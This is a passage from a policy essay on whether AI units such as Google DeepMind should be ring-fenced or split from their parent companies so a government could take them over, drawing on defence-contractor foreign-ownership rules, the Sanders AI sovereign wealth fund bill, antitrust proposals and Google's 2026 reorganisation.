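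| Affiliated operations plan | Services, suppliers and staff in common with affiliates, and joint commercial work | Data centres, payroll, security staff and joint product teams |
| Visitation plan | Visits between the company and its affiliates | Meetings with the parent's engineers |
| Facilities location plan | Premises close to an affiliate, such as offices in the same building or campus | Laboratories on the parent's campus |

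The affiliated operations plan is the most detailed. For each service, the company must tell DCSA who provides it, who pays, what software the companies share and what kinds of information pass between them, and it must get approval before the service starts. The *AOP Guide*, published in 2016 by DCSA's predecessor, DSS, warned contractors that they probably shared some services with an affiliate and might struggle to identify them all.

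For an AI unit, such a plan would also serve as a list of what a government would have to replace on the day of a takeover. That list would be useful even if the other ring-fencing measures were never adopted.

The communications plan also has to prevent the owner from using calls and messages to influence the business in ways that could harm classified work. Visits need advance approval, and many agreements require seven days' notice. The outside directors or proxy holders sit on a security committee with the company's cleared officers, and DCSA meets the committee at least once a year. According to DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities*, their duties include making sure the agency learns of any known attempt to break the agreement.

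Technology control plans make the contractor rules a better starting point for AI than either the bank caps or section 272. An inspector enforcing such a plan would ask why a copy of the unit's weights was on the parent's servers, whereas a bank examiner would ask what the parent had paid for it. TikTok's American venture is a later attempt to separate a company's technology from a foreign owner.

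### Why an AI unit would be a harder case

The existing rules would have to be changed to cover Google DeepMind or SpaceX's AI unit, because they concern foreign owners and both parents are American. They also work only when the company wants something from the government. A contractor accepts proxy holders because it would otherwise lose classified work, and an owner who dislikes the terms can give up the contracts.

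In May 2026 the Defense Department proposed extending its checks on foreign ownership, control or influence to some unclassified work. The checks now apply only when a contract requires access to classified information, according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Proposed Rule Would Impose New FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026). The proposal covers contracts above $5 million, and the department estimates that it could affect 37,740 companies and other bodies. Commercial products and services would stay exempt unless a senior official found a security risk. The proposal would give the government more leverage only over suppliers with foreign ties.

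DCSA already has trouble keeping up with its inspections. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the agency carried out about 4,600 security reviews in the 2025 fiscal year, less than 40 per cent of the number required, and recorded 815 violations. The agency had 479 staff that year and spent $163.2 million overseeing more than 12,500 facilities, most of them with no foreign owner. CODSIA (2026), a council of defence and technology trade associations, urged the department to strengthen the agency and test the new process before enforcing it widely.

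An AI regulator would have perhaps half a dozen companies to watch, which is a manageable number, but each inspection would be much harder. A secret drawing is easy to recognise in the wrong office because it normally carries a classification mark, but when an inspector finds a useful idea about how to train a model, someone has to decide whether it belongs to the unit or is just something a good engineer knows.

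Experience with the strict agreements is also more limited than the size of the programme suggests. In 2011, the Department of Defense listed 16 contractors under special security agreements and nine under proxy agreements. *What Every FSO and Executive Needs to Know About FOCI Compliance*, from the compliance firm ISI Defense, gives a more recent figure of about 920 facilities with some kind of foreign-ownership plan. But one company can have many facilities, and a plan can be as mild as a board resolution that denies a minority shareholder access to secrets.

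A foreign owner can profit from an American contractor without seeing its classified work. But the parent of an AI unit wants the model itself, because its products are built on it. A technology control plan strict enough to keep the weights from the parent would change how those products run. It would also come late, since the parent's engineers may already have the weights and the training methods, and blocking future transfers wouldn't undo earlier ones.

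The other difficulty is that an AI unit may get nearly all its computing from its parent. Most foreign-owned contractors are probably small compared with a frontier AI unit, although the American business of BAE Systems, a British arms maker, is a large exception. These contractors usually have their own workshops and engineers, and might share a payroll system or some office software with their owners. A company under a proxy agreement must be able to survive as a business without its foreign owner. An AI unit that relied on its parent's computing would fail that test unless it already had data centres of its own or a supply contract that the parent could not cancel.

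## The case for splitting the AI business off entirely

A ring-fence leaves the AI unit and the rest of the group with one owner, who can profit by getting around it. Supporters of full separation would give the two businesses different owners, so that they dealt with each other as unrelated companies. Britain's bank commission rejected full separation for banks, partly because of the cost, but a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would impose it on every large company that combines AI with other business.

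### What a common owner can do to a fence

Suppose the government and the parent each own half of an AI company, and the parent owns all of the data-centre business that supplies it. If the parent raises the price of computing by $1 billion a year, it loses $500 million through its share of the AI company but earns $1 billion through the data-centre business. It gains $500 million at the public's expense. A rule requiring arm's-length terms would forbid this, but a regulator would have to notice that the price was too high. A parent that owned the whole AI company would gain nothing from the overcharge, so a public stake makes a ring-fence harder to police.

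After a split, the AI company's owners would have good reason to refuse the higher price and to guard the model weights. When a fenced unit gives its parent a copy of the weights, the parent loses nothing, because it owns the unit, but an independent company would be giving away its main product. This is probably the best argument for a split, because neither the British bank rules nor the American limits on affiliates would stop the copying.

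The argument is weaker just after the split. If the parent gives the AI company's shares to its own shareholders, the same people own both companies at first. The companies' interests diverge only as the shares change hands, and may not diverge much if a founder keeps a large stake in both.

Lina Khan, a legal scholar who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, collected six justifications for splitting companies up. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) applies them to cloud computing. A split can remove conflicts of interest, stop a company from using profits in one market to dominate another, make an industry more resilient, promote diversity, limit concentrated power and make the rules easier to administer. Congress has required such splits before, as when it barred railways from owning coal mines in 1906.

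Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, finds conflicts of interest throughout the cloud business. The parent companies of the big cloud providers are often supplier, customer, competitor and investor to the same firm. Google, for example, sells computing power to Anthropic, owns part of it and competes with it.

A conglomerate can use profits from search, shopping or office software to pay for training models. Because of this cross-subsidy, nobody outside the company knows whether the AI unit could survive alone. An independent AI company would have to raise its own money, and a government taking it over would at least know what it cost to run.

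A split would also be easier to check than a ring-fence. A regulator could look at who owns the shares and who sits on the boards, whereas a ring-fence requires it to review prices, staff and network access for as long as the ring-fence lasts. The American agency that does these reviews for defence contractors is already far behind.

### The Sanders bill

Sen. Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill aimed at public ownership, in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. His office argued in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the public should own half of the largest AI companies because AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge. It estimated that the shares would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. In an NPR interview, *Sen. Bernie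 Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, he called the public's seats on company boards "the more important point".

The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, according to Munis (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes it as unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. The bill is still useful here because it tries to distinguish in law between a company's AI business and the rest of its operations.

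The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* covers any corporation or partnership whose AI businesses take in more than $200 million a year. The threshold is based on gross receipts, so a company that loses money can still qualify. Companies under common control count as one, so a group can't avoid the threshold by spreading its AI work over many small subsidiaries. According to the bill's official summary, businesses that buy more than $25 million of AI products would also have to report their purchases to the tax authorities.

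A business is an AI business if it engages in "activities related to" any of the following:

- **AI data centres.** A site counts if a company uses it to develop or run AI models at scale. It also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks that can take at least 20 kilowatts each, whatever the computers are doing.
- **AI computing infrastructure.** This means chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for AI data centres or for training and running models at scale.
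- **AI services.** These are the development, distribution or sale of a model trained with at least 10^25 operations.
- **Advanced robotics.** This covers research on, and production of, machines that use AI to do commercial or industrial tasks with some independence from human control.

The Treasury would adjust the computing threshold every year to keep it equivalent to 10^25 operations today. If a better method let a developer train the same model with a tenth of the computing, the threshold would presumably fall to 10^24.

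Section 4 of the bill defines structural separation, its term for a split, in five parts. The AI company may not run any other business. It may not own shares in another kind of business, lend to it or otherwise finance it. No organisation engaged in another business may hold the AI company. The AI company may not share an officer or director with a company outside the bill's definition, and it may not enter a joint venture with one.

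Together these rules prohibit a ring-fence, because Alphabet could not remain the parent of an AI subsidiary. The rule on who may hold the company is worded too broadly. Read literally, it would exclude insurers and fund managers, which can hardly be the intention. In other ways the rules are quite loose. They seem to let one person own large stakes in both companies, so Elon Musk could keep shares in both SpaceX's rocket business and its AI business, although he could be an officer or director of only one. AI companies could also keep owning parts of each other.

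The FTC, which enforces competition and consumer law, would have to make each company complete its split within 90 days of the law's enactment. A company that met the law's definition later would have 90 days from that point. Barclays took years to build its ring-fenced bank, even though it did not have to find new owners for any part of its business.

### What the government would get

Only the separated AI company would owe the tax, which it would pay in new shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the Treasury. If Alphabet distributed its AI business to its shareholders, an investor with 1 per cent of Alphabet would then own 1 per cent of the remaining company and 0.5 per cent of the AI company. The Treasury would receive half of every class of shares, so founders could not keep control through shares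 with extra votes. Whenever the company issued more shares, it would have to give the Treasury an equal number.

Whether the plan counts as a tax is a legal question. The LPE Project, a forum for left-leaning legal scholars, published an argument that Congress can use its taxing power to collect stock instead of cash. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, called the plan "straight up confiscation of property", according to The Next Web (2026).

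A commission of seven would vote the shares and choose the public's directors, who could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit. This falls well short of a takeover, because half the votes can block a proposal but not pass one, and a training run may never come to a vote. The president could not dismiss the commissioners merely for disagreeing, so would need some other power to stop a model overnight. The split would help with that, because an order could name a company that contained the AI business and had no parent company.

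The bill sets out the public's shareholding in far more detail than the split. Section 4, on the split, takes up less than two pages and doesn't mention data, staff, patents or transitional services (temporary contracts that keep things like payroll and computers running after a sale). The bill bars shared officers and directors, but if a Google engineer works half the week on Gemini, the company's main AI model, and half on search ranking, it doesn't specify which company gets the engineer. It also doesn't specify which company gets the search records that helped to train the model, and it has no equivalent of Britain's transfer scheme for banks.

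It also doesn't bar the former parent from keeping a copy of the weights. The definition of an AI business would provide some protection, probably by accident. If the parent kept selling the model and earned more than $200 million from it, it would become an AI company again and have to split a second time. A parent that used the copy only inside its own products might avoid a second split.

The enforcement also has a gap. The tax is due when the split is completed or at the deadline, whichever comes first, but it applies to "the separated entity". If Alphabet missed the deadline, the tax would be due with no separated company to pay it. Underpayment raises the government's share to 60 per cent, but it is unclear whose shares those would be.

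### Sorting Alphabet into two piles

Google DeepMind is easy to assign. It develops Gemini, whose leading versions are almost certainly above the computing threshold, so it would go to the AI company. Google's AI chips would go there too, because they are semiconductors for AI data centres.

Most of Google Cloud would probably go with the AI business. The definition of a data centre covers all the buildings and equipment on a site and any connected sites, so Google could not keep one hall for email and give up the next. A large modern site with enough power and cooling would count even if it only stored photographs, though some older sites might not. The cloud division also sells office software, which would be an ordinary business if Gemini were not built into it.

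Search is the hardest part to separate. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) notes that AI-written summaries appear above about one in five pages of Google results, and that users can switch to a tab to converse with Gemini. That tab looks like distribution of an AI model. The summaries are a less clear case, because the user receives a few sentences the model wrote but doesn't interact with it directly. The list of ten links may not involve a frontier model. All of these can appear on one screen, funded by the same advertisements.

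On a narrow reading, only a business that supplies the model itself provides AI services. Search would stay outside the AI company and buy its summaries from it. But "activities related to" AI services could easily include a search engine built on Gemini. YouTube, Maps and Android could then be included too, because Google has put AI into all of them. In that case, Alphabet would have little left to separate, and the government would own half of nearly the whole company.

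Even the narrow reading produces an odd AI company. It would include Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi business, because a driverless car is a machine that uses AI to do a commercial task. It would also own most of the data centres that search and email run on. This would end the AI unit's dependence on its parent for computing, but make the rest of the group depend on the AI company. A government that closed the whole AI company could therefore shut down Google's search engine, even though the law had left search out of that company.

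Meta develops its own models but earns nearly all its money from advertising. If that advertising counts as AI receipts, the government takes half of Facebook. If it doesn't, Meta's AI receipts might not reach $200 million, depending on how much computing and AI it sells directly.

### Whether anyone can tell AI from other business

Critics immediately pointed out how hard it would be to separate AI from a company's other business. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* compared the line between AI and non-AI business to the one between online and offline business in 1998, which soon blurred. *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence*, from the free-market think tank R Street, argued that the companies' systems are hard to divide because AI is "baked into" almost all their services. It also objected that a split would cut off the internal subsidies that pay for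 advanced computing, and that the bill would apply to companies such as Dell, IBM, Tesla and Nvidia.

Supporters have said little in reply. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, written before the bill, Sanders conceded that a government stake in a company only partly in AI "is complicated" and promised details. Those details were the definitions above and a power for the Treasury to write regulations about the tax. Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie’s AI Wealth Fund Idea Don’t Hold Up* (2026) defended the plan against different objections, from people who doubt AI's value and people who oppose public ownership. No supporter seems to have published a detailed method for sorting the businesses of a mixed company.

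Ramzanali's cloud plan offers a partial answer. Because cloud companies sell hundreds of products, a federal standards agency would publish a list of the common categories within six months. The duty to split would not depend on the list, so a company could not delay by disputing it. A similar list for AI would settle many cases, though someone would have to update it constantly.

The objection applies more to the wording of this bill than to the idea of a split. It is hard to decide whether a search engine is an AI product, but much easier to identify who trains Gemini, where the training code is and which computers hold the weights. A law that separated only frontier model development would split off Google DeepMind and make search its customer. It would leave out Waymo, Dell and the makers of warehouse robots. However, the public stake would be smaller, and Google would lose whatever it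 gains by building its models and products together.

Other critics object to the public stake. The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan E. Sanders share the senator's aims but would prefer taxes and a publicly run AI model. They think a public stake ties the government to the companies' profits. Schneier's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* argues that if the fund owned half of Nvidia, the fund's managers would support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* reports that Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute doubts the government can neutrally regulate companies it partly owns. The American Action Forum worries about coordination, because directors with the same goals would sit on the boards of competing companies. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate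 them, but the group doubts that anyone could enforce this.

A government could avoid these problems by ordering a split and taking no shares. That might also suit a government mainly worried about a dangerous model. If every citizen received a yearly payment from AI profits, a president would find it harder to halt training, especially before an election.

### Antitrust plans that cut between models and computers

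Other American proposals would also break up the big technology companies, but would divide them differently. In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali calls for a "Glass-Steagall for AI", after the 1933 law that separated commercial banks from investment banks and split J. P. Morgan in two. Companies that make AI models or software that uses AI could not own data centres, chip businesses or cloud services, but they could still rent computing from independent suppliers.

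A full split is meant to prevent a financial crash. Ramzanali argues that conglomerates use profits from their older monopolies to speculate on AI models, and that this speculation creates demand for chips and data centres that the same companies own or invest in. An independent cloud company would have less reason to subsidise a model developer, and the developer would have to convince outside investors that it needed the computers.

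Alphabet would keep its software and give up Google Cloud, its chips and its data centres. Microsoft would spin off its cloud business, and Amazon would separate its cloud business from its retail business. SpaceX would have to undo its merger with xAI or give up its plan for data centres in space. The two proposals would have almost opposite effects on Alphabet. The Sanders column shows the likely reading of the bill.

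| Part of Alphabet | Sanders bill | Glass-Steagall for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Goes to the AI company | Stays with Alphabet |
| AI chips | Go to the AI company | Leave Alphabet |
| Google Cloud and data centres | Mostly go to the AI company | Leave Alphabet |
| Search built on Gemini | Unclear | Stays with Alphabet |

The Vanderbilt plan avoids the problem of classifying search, because it keeps models and applications together. Ramzanali thinks separating them may be too difficult at present, since developers still build many of their best products around their own models. But the plan would not help a government that wanted to split off only Google DeepMind, because the unit would stay in the same company as search and advertising while its computers would belong to a different one.

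Ramzanali's earlier cloud plan, which includes a sample bill, would require a similar split but is more carefully drafted. Companies would have 12 months to comply, four times as long as Sanders allows. The ban on shared directors would also cover employees and contractors. A cloud company could not keep even a "beneficial interest" in an AI business, a term that includes access to the business's competitively sensitive information, so the bill would restrict some of the sharing that section 4 of the Sanders bill does not address. It would not apply to a company that builds data centres only for itself, as Meta has done. Ramzanali also argues that shareholders would not necessarily lose money in a split, since investors sometimes value the parts of a conglomerate more highly than the whole.

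The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, lists several possible separations in *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market*. One would keep cloud companies out of the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers build products on. Others would make technology companies sell their cloud businesses, or stop chip designers from investing in AI developers. AI Now also suggests barring foundation model developers from other AI-related markets. Depending on how a law defined those markets, this could separate Google DeepMind from both Google's cloud business and its search engine. Of these options, this one is closest to what a government would need if it wanted to take over only the model-building.

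## The case against separation: integration, whole-company control and no state control

Supporters of a fence or a split want a government to be able to take over the model-building without taking the rest of the group. Others reject that aim. Google's managers argue that close ties to the rest of the group improve the company's AI. Advocates of public control of whole companies think a state that held only the AI unit would leave much of the danger or much of the money outside its control. Free-market critics don't want a government to take over any part of an AI developer, so they see no merit in making it easier. Nearly all of them were arguing about other plans, but their arguments also apply to an AI fence.

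### DeepMind's search for independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London research company, in 2014 (SiliconANGLE, *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves*, 2026). The founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale, then spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give them more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had considered a non-profit-style structure because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. Hassabis told staff that a board of mostly senior Google executives would review the ethics of the unit's work.

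DeepMind's attempt to gain autonomy from Google is probably the closest anyone has come to ring-fencing an AI unit inside a conglomerate. The founders wanted protection from their parent company, whereas a government would want a unit it could take over, but both aims call for a separate company with its own board and limits on what the parent can order. Google refused this to researchers it had paid hundreds of millions of dollars to acquire. It would presumably resist a government-imposed ring-fence even more.

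After ChatGPT appeared, Google moved towards integration. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its own AI research group in California. Pichai said that one team "backed by the computational resources of Google" would make much faster progress, according to Fortune (2023). In 2024 the team behind the Gemini app, Google's chatbot, joined the merged unit. Google's announcement, *The AI opportunity*, said this would help developers learn sooner how people used the models, bring new models to the app faster, and make post-training (the stage in which developers shape a trained model's behaviour) more efficient.

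In June 2025 Kavukcuoglu, then DeepMind's chief technology officer, also became Google's chief AI architect. Pichai wanted him to bring the models into Google's products with "more seamless integration", according to Semafor's *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments*. A ring-fence would restore many of the boundaries these changes removed.

### The 2026 reorganisation, according to Google and to its staff

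When Kavukcuoglu took over from Hassabis in August 2026, Google presented the change as a way to speed up. The memos by Pichai and Hassabis in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* put Kavukcuoglu in charge of Gemini's development, frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve outside developers. Hassabis described the unit as "the AI engine room of Google". He also wrote that Google was the only company with "the full stack", meaning its own infrastructure, cloud business, frontier models and applications. The word "only" is open to dispute, since Amazon and Microsoft also design chips, sell cloud computing and train models.

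Staff gave reporters a less positive account. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers said the lab was losing some of its independence, partly because nobody had replaced Hassabis as chief executive. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Another said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Some employees also told Axios that they saw a further loss of independence (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026).

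The Financial Times spoke to twelve current and former employees and others who knew the company. A Chinese summary of its report, 凤凰网科技's *外媒：谷歌人事大调整旨在权力转移 AI控制权交还创始人布林* (2026), says control was moving from London to California and commercial urgency was overriding a research culture more than a decade old. Some of those interviewed said senior managers were disappointed by how little attention Hassabis paid to commercial needs. One source of friction was his decision to give away AlphaFold, the protein-structure prediction system that won him a share of a Nobel prize.

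A Google spokesperson denied to Nolan that power was shifting to California, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research. Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, thought the change only confirmed what had already happened, since Kavukcuoglu had been running the research for quite some time. Mallaby's comment appears in another Chinese report, 赵's *研究老臣离任、整合DeepMind！谷歌AI战略巨变，专注大模型业务*.

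The employees were anonymous and some were clearly unhappy, so their views may not be typical. But the two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a parent company can give a division considerable research freedom and still keep the power to withdraw it. The August changes did not give DeepMind any new right to refuse an instruction from Google, and a ring-fence would have to include such a right.

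Google also planned to move its "AI responsibility" team of about 90 people out of DeepMind in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how chatbots affect people. It was to join the global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, reports that team members feared losing access to the work of Gemini's developers. Some asked to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. Google said bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on the safety of its models.

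In 2024 Google had moved some of its responsible-AI staff the other way, into DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to its *Building for our AI future*. Both moves may have been sensible, but they show how easily a parent can redraw an AI unit. A law that fenced "Google DeepMind" by name might now leave out people who test its models for the most serious risks. The law would instead have to list the functions that belong inside the fence and stop the parent from moving them out.

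### Whether integration made the models better

DeepMind did some of its most celebrated work, including AlphaFold, before the merger with Google Brain. It already had Google's money and computers, so this is evidence for a loose connection to a rich parent rather than for independence. The merged unit then produced Gemini 3, which beat every rival in late 2025, according to Nolan. By August 2026 the unit had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates. Google has since released Gemini 4 and is again among the leading developers. These changes happened within about a year in the same organisation, so its corporate structure can't explain much of the difference.

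Integration may have caused some of the trouble. One engineer told Nolan that Google was slow to work on coding because it was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. A company without a search engine would not have had the first distraction. Dean made a related point when he left to start Discovery Loop, telling The New York Times that outside a public company he could make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest, Axios reported.

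Google could answer that it had not integrated enough. Researchers kept working on two continents after the 2023 merger, which slowed decisions and frustrated people in both places, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). On this view, the August changes completed the integration.

The parent's money is the most convincing part of Google's case. The company plans to spend as much as $205 billion on capital projects in 2026, and SiliconANGLE notes that this spending made Alphabet's cash flow negative for the first time. Few independent research companies could afford anything close to that. But OpenAI and Anthropic have reached the frontier with outside investors and rented computers, so an AI unit doesn't need a parent to build leading models. A fenced unit would have one advantage over both companies, because its parent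 could still invest in it.

Integration might also strengthen the parent without strengthening the AI unit. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google could do very well in AI even if its models were not the best, because it also has chips, cloud and applications. This gives Alphabet's shareholders a good reason to oppose ring-fencing, but it is a much weaker reason for a government to worry that ring-fencing would ruin the models.

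### An economic model of integration

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-period mathematical model to examine more generally when an AI developer and the business that uses its models should belong to the same company. The developer charges a fee for its AI model, and a separate business, the deployer, adapts it for customers. In the second period, a rival developer offers another AI model. At Google, the developer would be Google DeepMind and the deployer might be the search engine.

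If the two businesses merge, the fee between them disappears. The deployer then keeps more of what it earns from each use, so it puts more effort into adapting the AI model. But the merged company also commits itself to its own model, even if the rival's would be cheaper to adapt.

The merged company's effort in the two periods is:

Q₁ = (1 + η)θ / 2c

Q₂ = (1 + η)(1 + kQ₁)θ / 2c

Here θ is the revenue from each unit of use, and c sets the cost of adaptation. Openness, η, means the information and tools the developer supplies, which make adaptation cheaper. The strength of learning, k, is how much adapting one AI model reduces the cost of adapting the same family again.

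In one of the paper's examples, θ is 5, c is 1 and η is 1.5, and the merged company's first-period effort is 6.25. A separate deployer paying a fee of 2.5 would keep half the revenue and, with the same openness, make half the effort, 3.125. The merged company's second-period effort stays at 6.25 if k is zero, but rises to about 10.2 if k is 0.1, because the first period's work makes the second period's easier.

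Xu and colleagues find that a merger raises the two businesses' joint profit, the benefit to consumers and overall welfare if learning is strong enough. If learning is weak, a merger can lower all three, because a separate deployer would have switched to the rival and the merged company forgoes the savings from switching. The loss is smaller if the merged company may use the rival's model for some of its work. For some values of the other variables, a merger is beneficial however weak the learning is.

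A fence with arm's-length terms would bring the fee back, because the search engine would pay Google DeepMind roughly what an outside customer pays. The search engine would then probably put less work into building Gemini into its results, and it would have more reason to compare Gemini with other models and buy whichever suited it best. On this reasoning, a fence does little harm unless changing models would waste a product team's years of experience with one of them, in which case the harm is large.

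The paper doesn't measure k for any real company. It mentions that the coding tool Cursor combines models from several developers, which suggests that some deployers can switch fairly cheaply. Search may be different, because Google has spent years fitting Gemini to it.

The economic model also can't be used to test Google's main argument, that contact with its products makes Gemini itself better. Xu and colleagues hold the quality of the underlying AI model fixed and study only how well the deployer adapts it. They leave out investment in research, and their measure of welfare does not include safety. The paper therefore gives a reason to expect some loss from ring-fencing, but it does not show whether the benefits would justify that loss.

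### Taking control of the whole company

Some people reject ring-fencing because it would leave too much with the present owners. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the United States should nationalise AI companies and that their owners "should get nothing". He was replying to some readers who had taken an earlier version of his argument as a call for a bailout, partly because France paid large sums to owners when it nationalised companies in the 1980s.

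He thinks a few very rich people control something like a weapon of mass destruction. He points out that researchers inside the companies speak of a serious chance of human extinction, and he does not trust the executives to tell the public the truth about it. He also objects that their technology is becoming part of the national security system. He therefore treats ownership as a matter of sovereignty and proposes using the Defense Production Act to take the companies, though American law may not allow it.

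At Alphabet or SpaceX, this would mean taking over much more than AI. But Ackerman would probably not accept ring-fencing the AI unit as a substitute, because the same owners would keep the unit until a takeover and the rest of the company afterwards.

A more practical argument for taking the whole company doesn't depend on distrusting anyone. Suppose a government took Google DeepMind because it had trained a dangerous model. Alphabet would still have its data centres, chip designers, cash and thousands of engineers, and might have a copy of the weights. It could hire a new research team and start again. SpaceX, in the same position, would also keep a satellite network through which it could offer a new model to millions of subscribers. If the danger comes from this combination of resources, removing one unit only delays it.

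But a government could deal with that danger without owning the whole group. It could ban the parent from training frontier models for some years and inspect its data centres to check compliance. This would be intrusive, but less so than running Alphabet. State ownership of the whole group would also give politicians control of YouTube, or in SpaceX's case the social network X, where people discuss those politicians. Keeping an AI unit and its computers together seems a weak reason to accept that.

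The other argument for the whole company is financial. In June 2026 President Trump said he wanted the government to take stakes in AI companies and create "almost a partnership with the American public". He planned to discuss the idea with 12 or 15 executives. According to reports quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), OpenAI had proposed by early July to give the government 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion.

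Alphabet was worth about $4.4 trillion in August, so a 5 per cent stake would come to some $220 billion. Most of that value would lie outside the AI unit, which has advantages for the public. If AI makes search advertising or cloud computing more profitable, a shareholder in the whole group gets part of the gain wherever it appears in the accounts. The parent also can't cheat such a shareholder by overcharging the AI unit for computing, as it could if the public held shares only in the unit.

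However, 5 per cent of the votes would not let a government stop a training run, inspect a model or choose a director against the wishes of the other shareholders. The stake might even make the government more reluctant to act against the company. The United States has sued Google for monopolising search, and a large stake in Alphabet would give it a financial interest in losing. Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, suspects that companies make the payments to avoid being attacked by the president. He also asks who would bear the loss if AI shares fell. Plans of this kind share out the proceeds of AI, but a government that wanted control would still need a ring-fence, a split or a full takeover.

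### Leaving the state out

Adam Thierer rejects all of these plans in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026). He distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the companies outright, from "soft" nationalisation through shares or profit-sharing deals. He thinks both rest on the mistaken belief that AI is too important to leave to competing companies.

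Thierer argues mainly that nobody knows in advance which technical ideas will work. Competing companies find out by trying different ones, and the failures lose out in the market. Under state ownership, officials would have to decide which companies to support and which methods to develop. He expects this to slow innovation, and he argues from the history of communications technology that central control also threatens free speech. For the problems that worry others, he prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

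A ring-fence is hard to place in this scheme. It leaves the company in private hands and could apply equally to every large group, so it looks like the ordinary regulation that Thierer is willing to consider. But its purpose would be to make state control feasible, and someone who thinks a takeover would always be a mistake has no reason to prepare for one.

Such a person could also argue that the preparations are themselves dangerous. At present, a president who wanted to take over Google DeepMind would have to work out what it consisted of and what would break without it. With a ring-fence in place, the company would already have listed both. A takeover would be easier and quicker, so a government might attempt one for worse reasons, such as a quarrel with the owner. Even a believable threat of takeover could be enough to win concessions.

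A takeover would also give the strongest models to a government that already commands the army and the police. Anthropic could turn down the military's demands because it was a private company, but a state-appointed manager could not refuse them. This objection is serious even for people who trust the present government, because the ring-fence would still be in place under the next one.

But private ownership is an uncertain safeguard. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Defense Department use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, according to Nolan. More than 580 Google employees asked Pichai to reconsider. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar agreements, so the government obtained wide use of most of the leading models by contract. A fenced unit with independent directors might find it easier to turn down such a deal, because the directors would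 not have to worry about the parent's other government business.

### The danger of an unprepared takeover

Governments take over companies even when they have not prepared to, which is the best reply to the fear that ring-fencing an AI unit would tempt them to take it over. Britain could not take Royal Bank of Scotland's retail business alone in 2008, so it rescued the whole group. A government that believed an AI model was about to cause a disaster might similarly give its order to whichever company it could name, or shut every data centre where the model might be running, and deal with the damage to email, hospitals and satellite links later.

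One weakness of the comparison is that Royal Bank of Scotland needed the money and its managers could hardly object, whereas Alphabet would object strongly, and the difficulty of running it might deter a government. In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened Anthropic, which has no other large business to disrupt. This is consistent with the idea that being part of a conglomerate protects an AI unit, but equally consistent with the simpler explanation that Google and the others gave the department the terms it wanted.

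Both sides could agree that a fence that reduced the damage from a takeover by two-thirds would still do more harm than good if it made a takeover more than three times as likely, assuming that every takeover is harmful. If some takeovers would prevent a disaster, the fence looks better, because making those more likely is a benefit. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers.

The law could reduce the temptation by setting conditions on a takeover, such as a court's approval, a published reason and an expiry date after a few months. These conditions would do little to stop a government that was willing to ignore the courts, but such a government could also seize a company without a ring-fence.

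### What would settle the disagreement

People who disagree about the proper role of the state will not all be persuaded by facts. Still, much of the dispute over a fence depends on things that someone could find out:

- **How much do a group's products improve its models?** Google could compare models trained with and without recent data and feedback from its products. If the difference is small, the case for integration is mostly about the parent's profits. If it is large, a fence would weaken the unit that the state wanted to preserve.
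- **How easily can a product change models?** The parent could test its search engine or office software on an older model or a rival's. This would measure the cost of arm's-length terms, and also how well the rest of the group would survive a takeover.
- **How soon could the parent start again?** If Alphabet could rebuild a frontier model within a few months of losing Google DeepMind, a fence would not be enough to stop a dangerous project. The answer depends on whether anyone can divide the computers, the weights and the know-how, and on how many of the staff would stay with the unit.
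- **Do governments use takeover powers more often when the powers are easy to use?** Banking and utility law offer some cases to study. Frequent use for political reasons would support Thierer's side.
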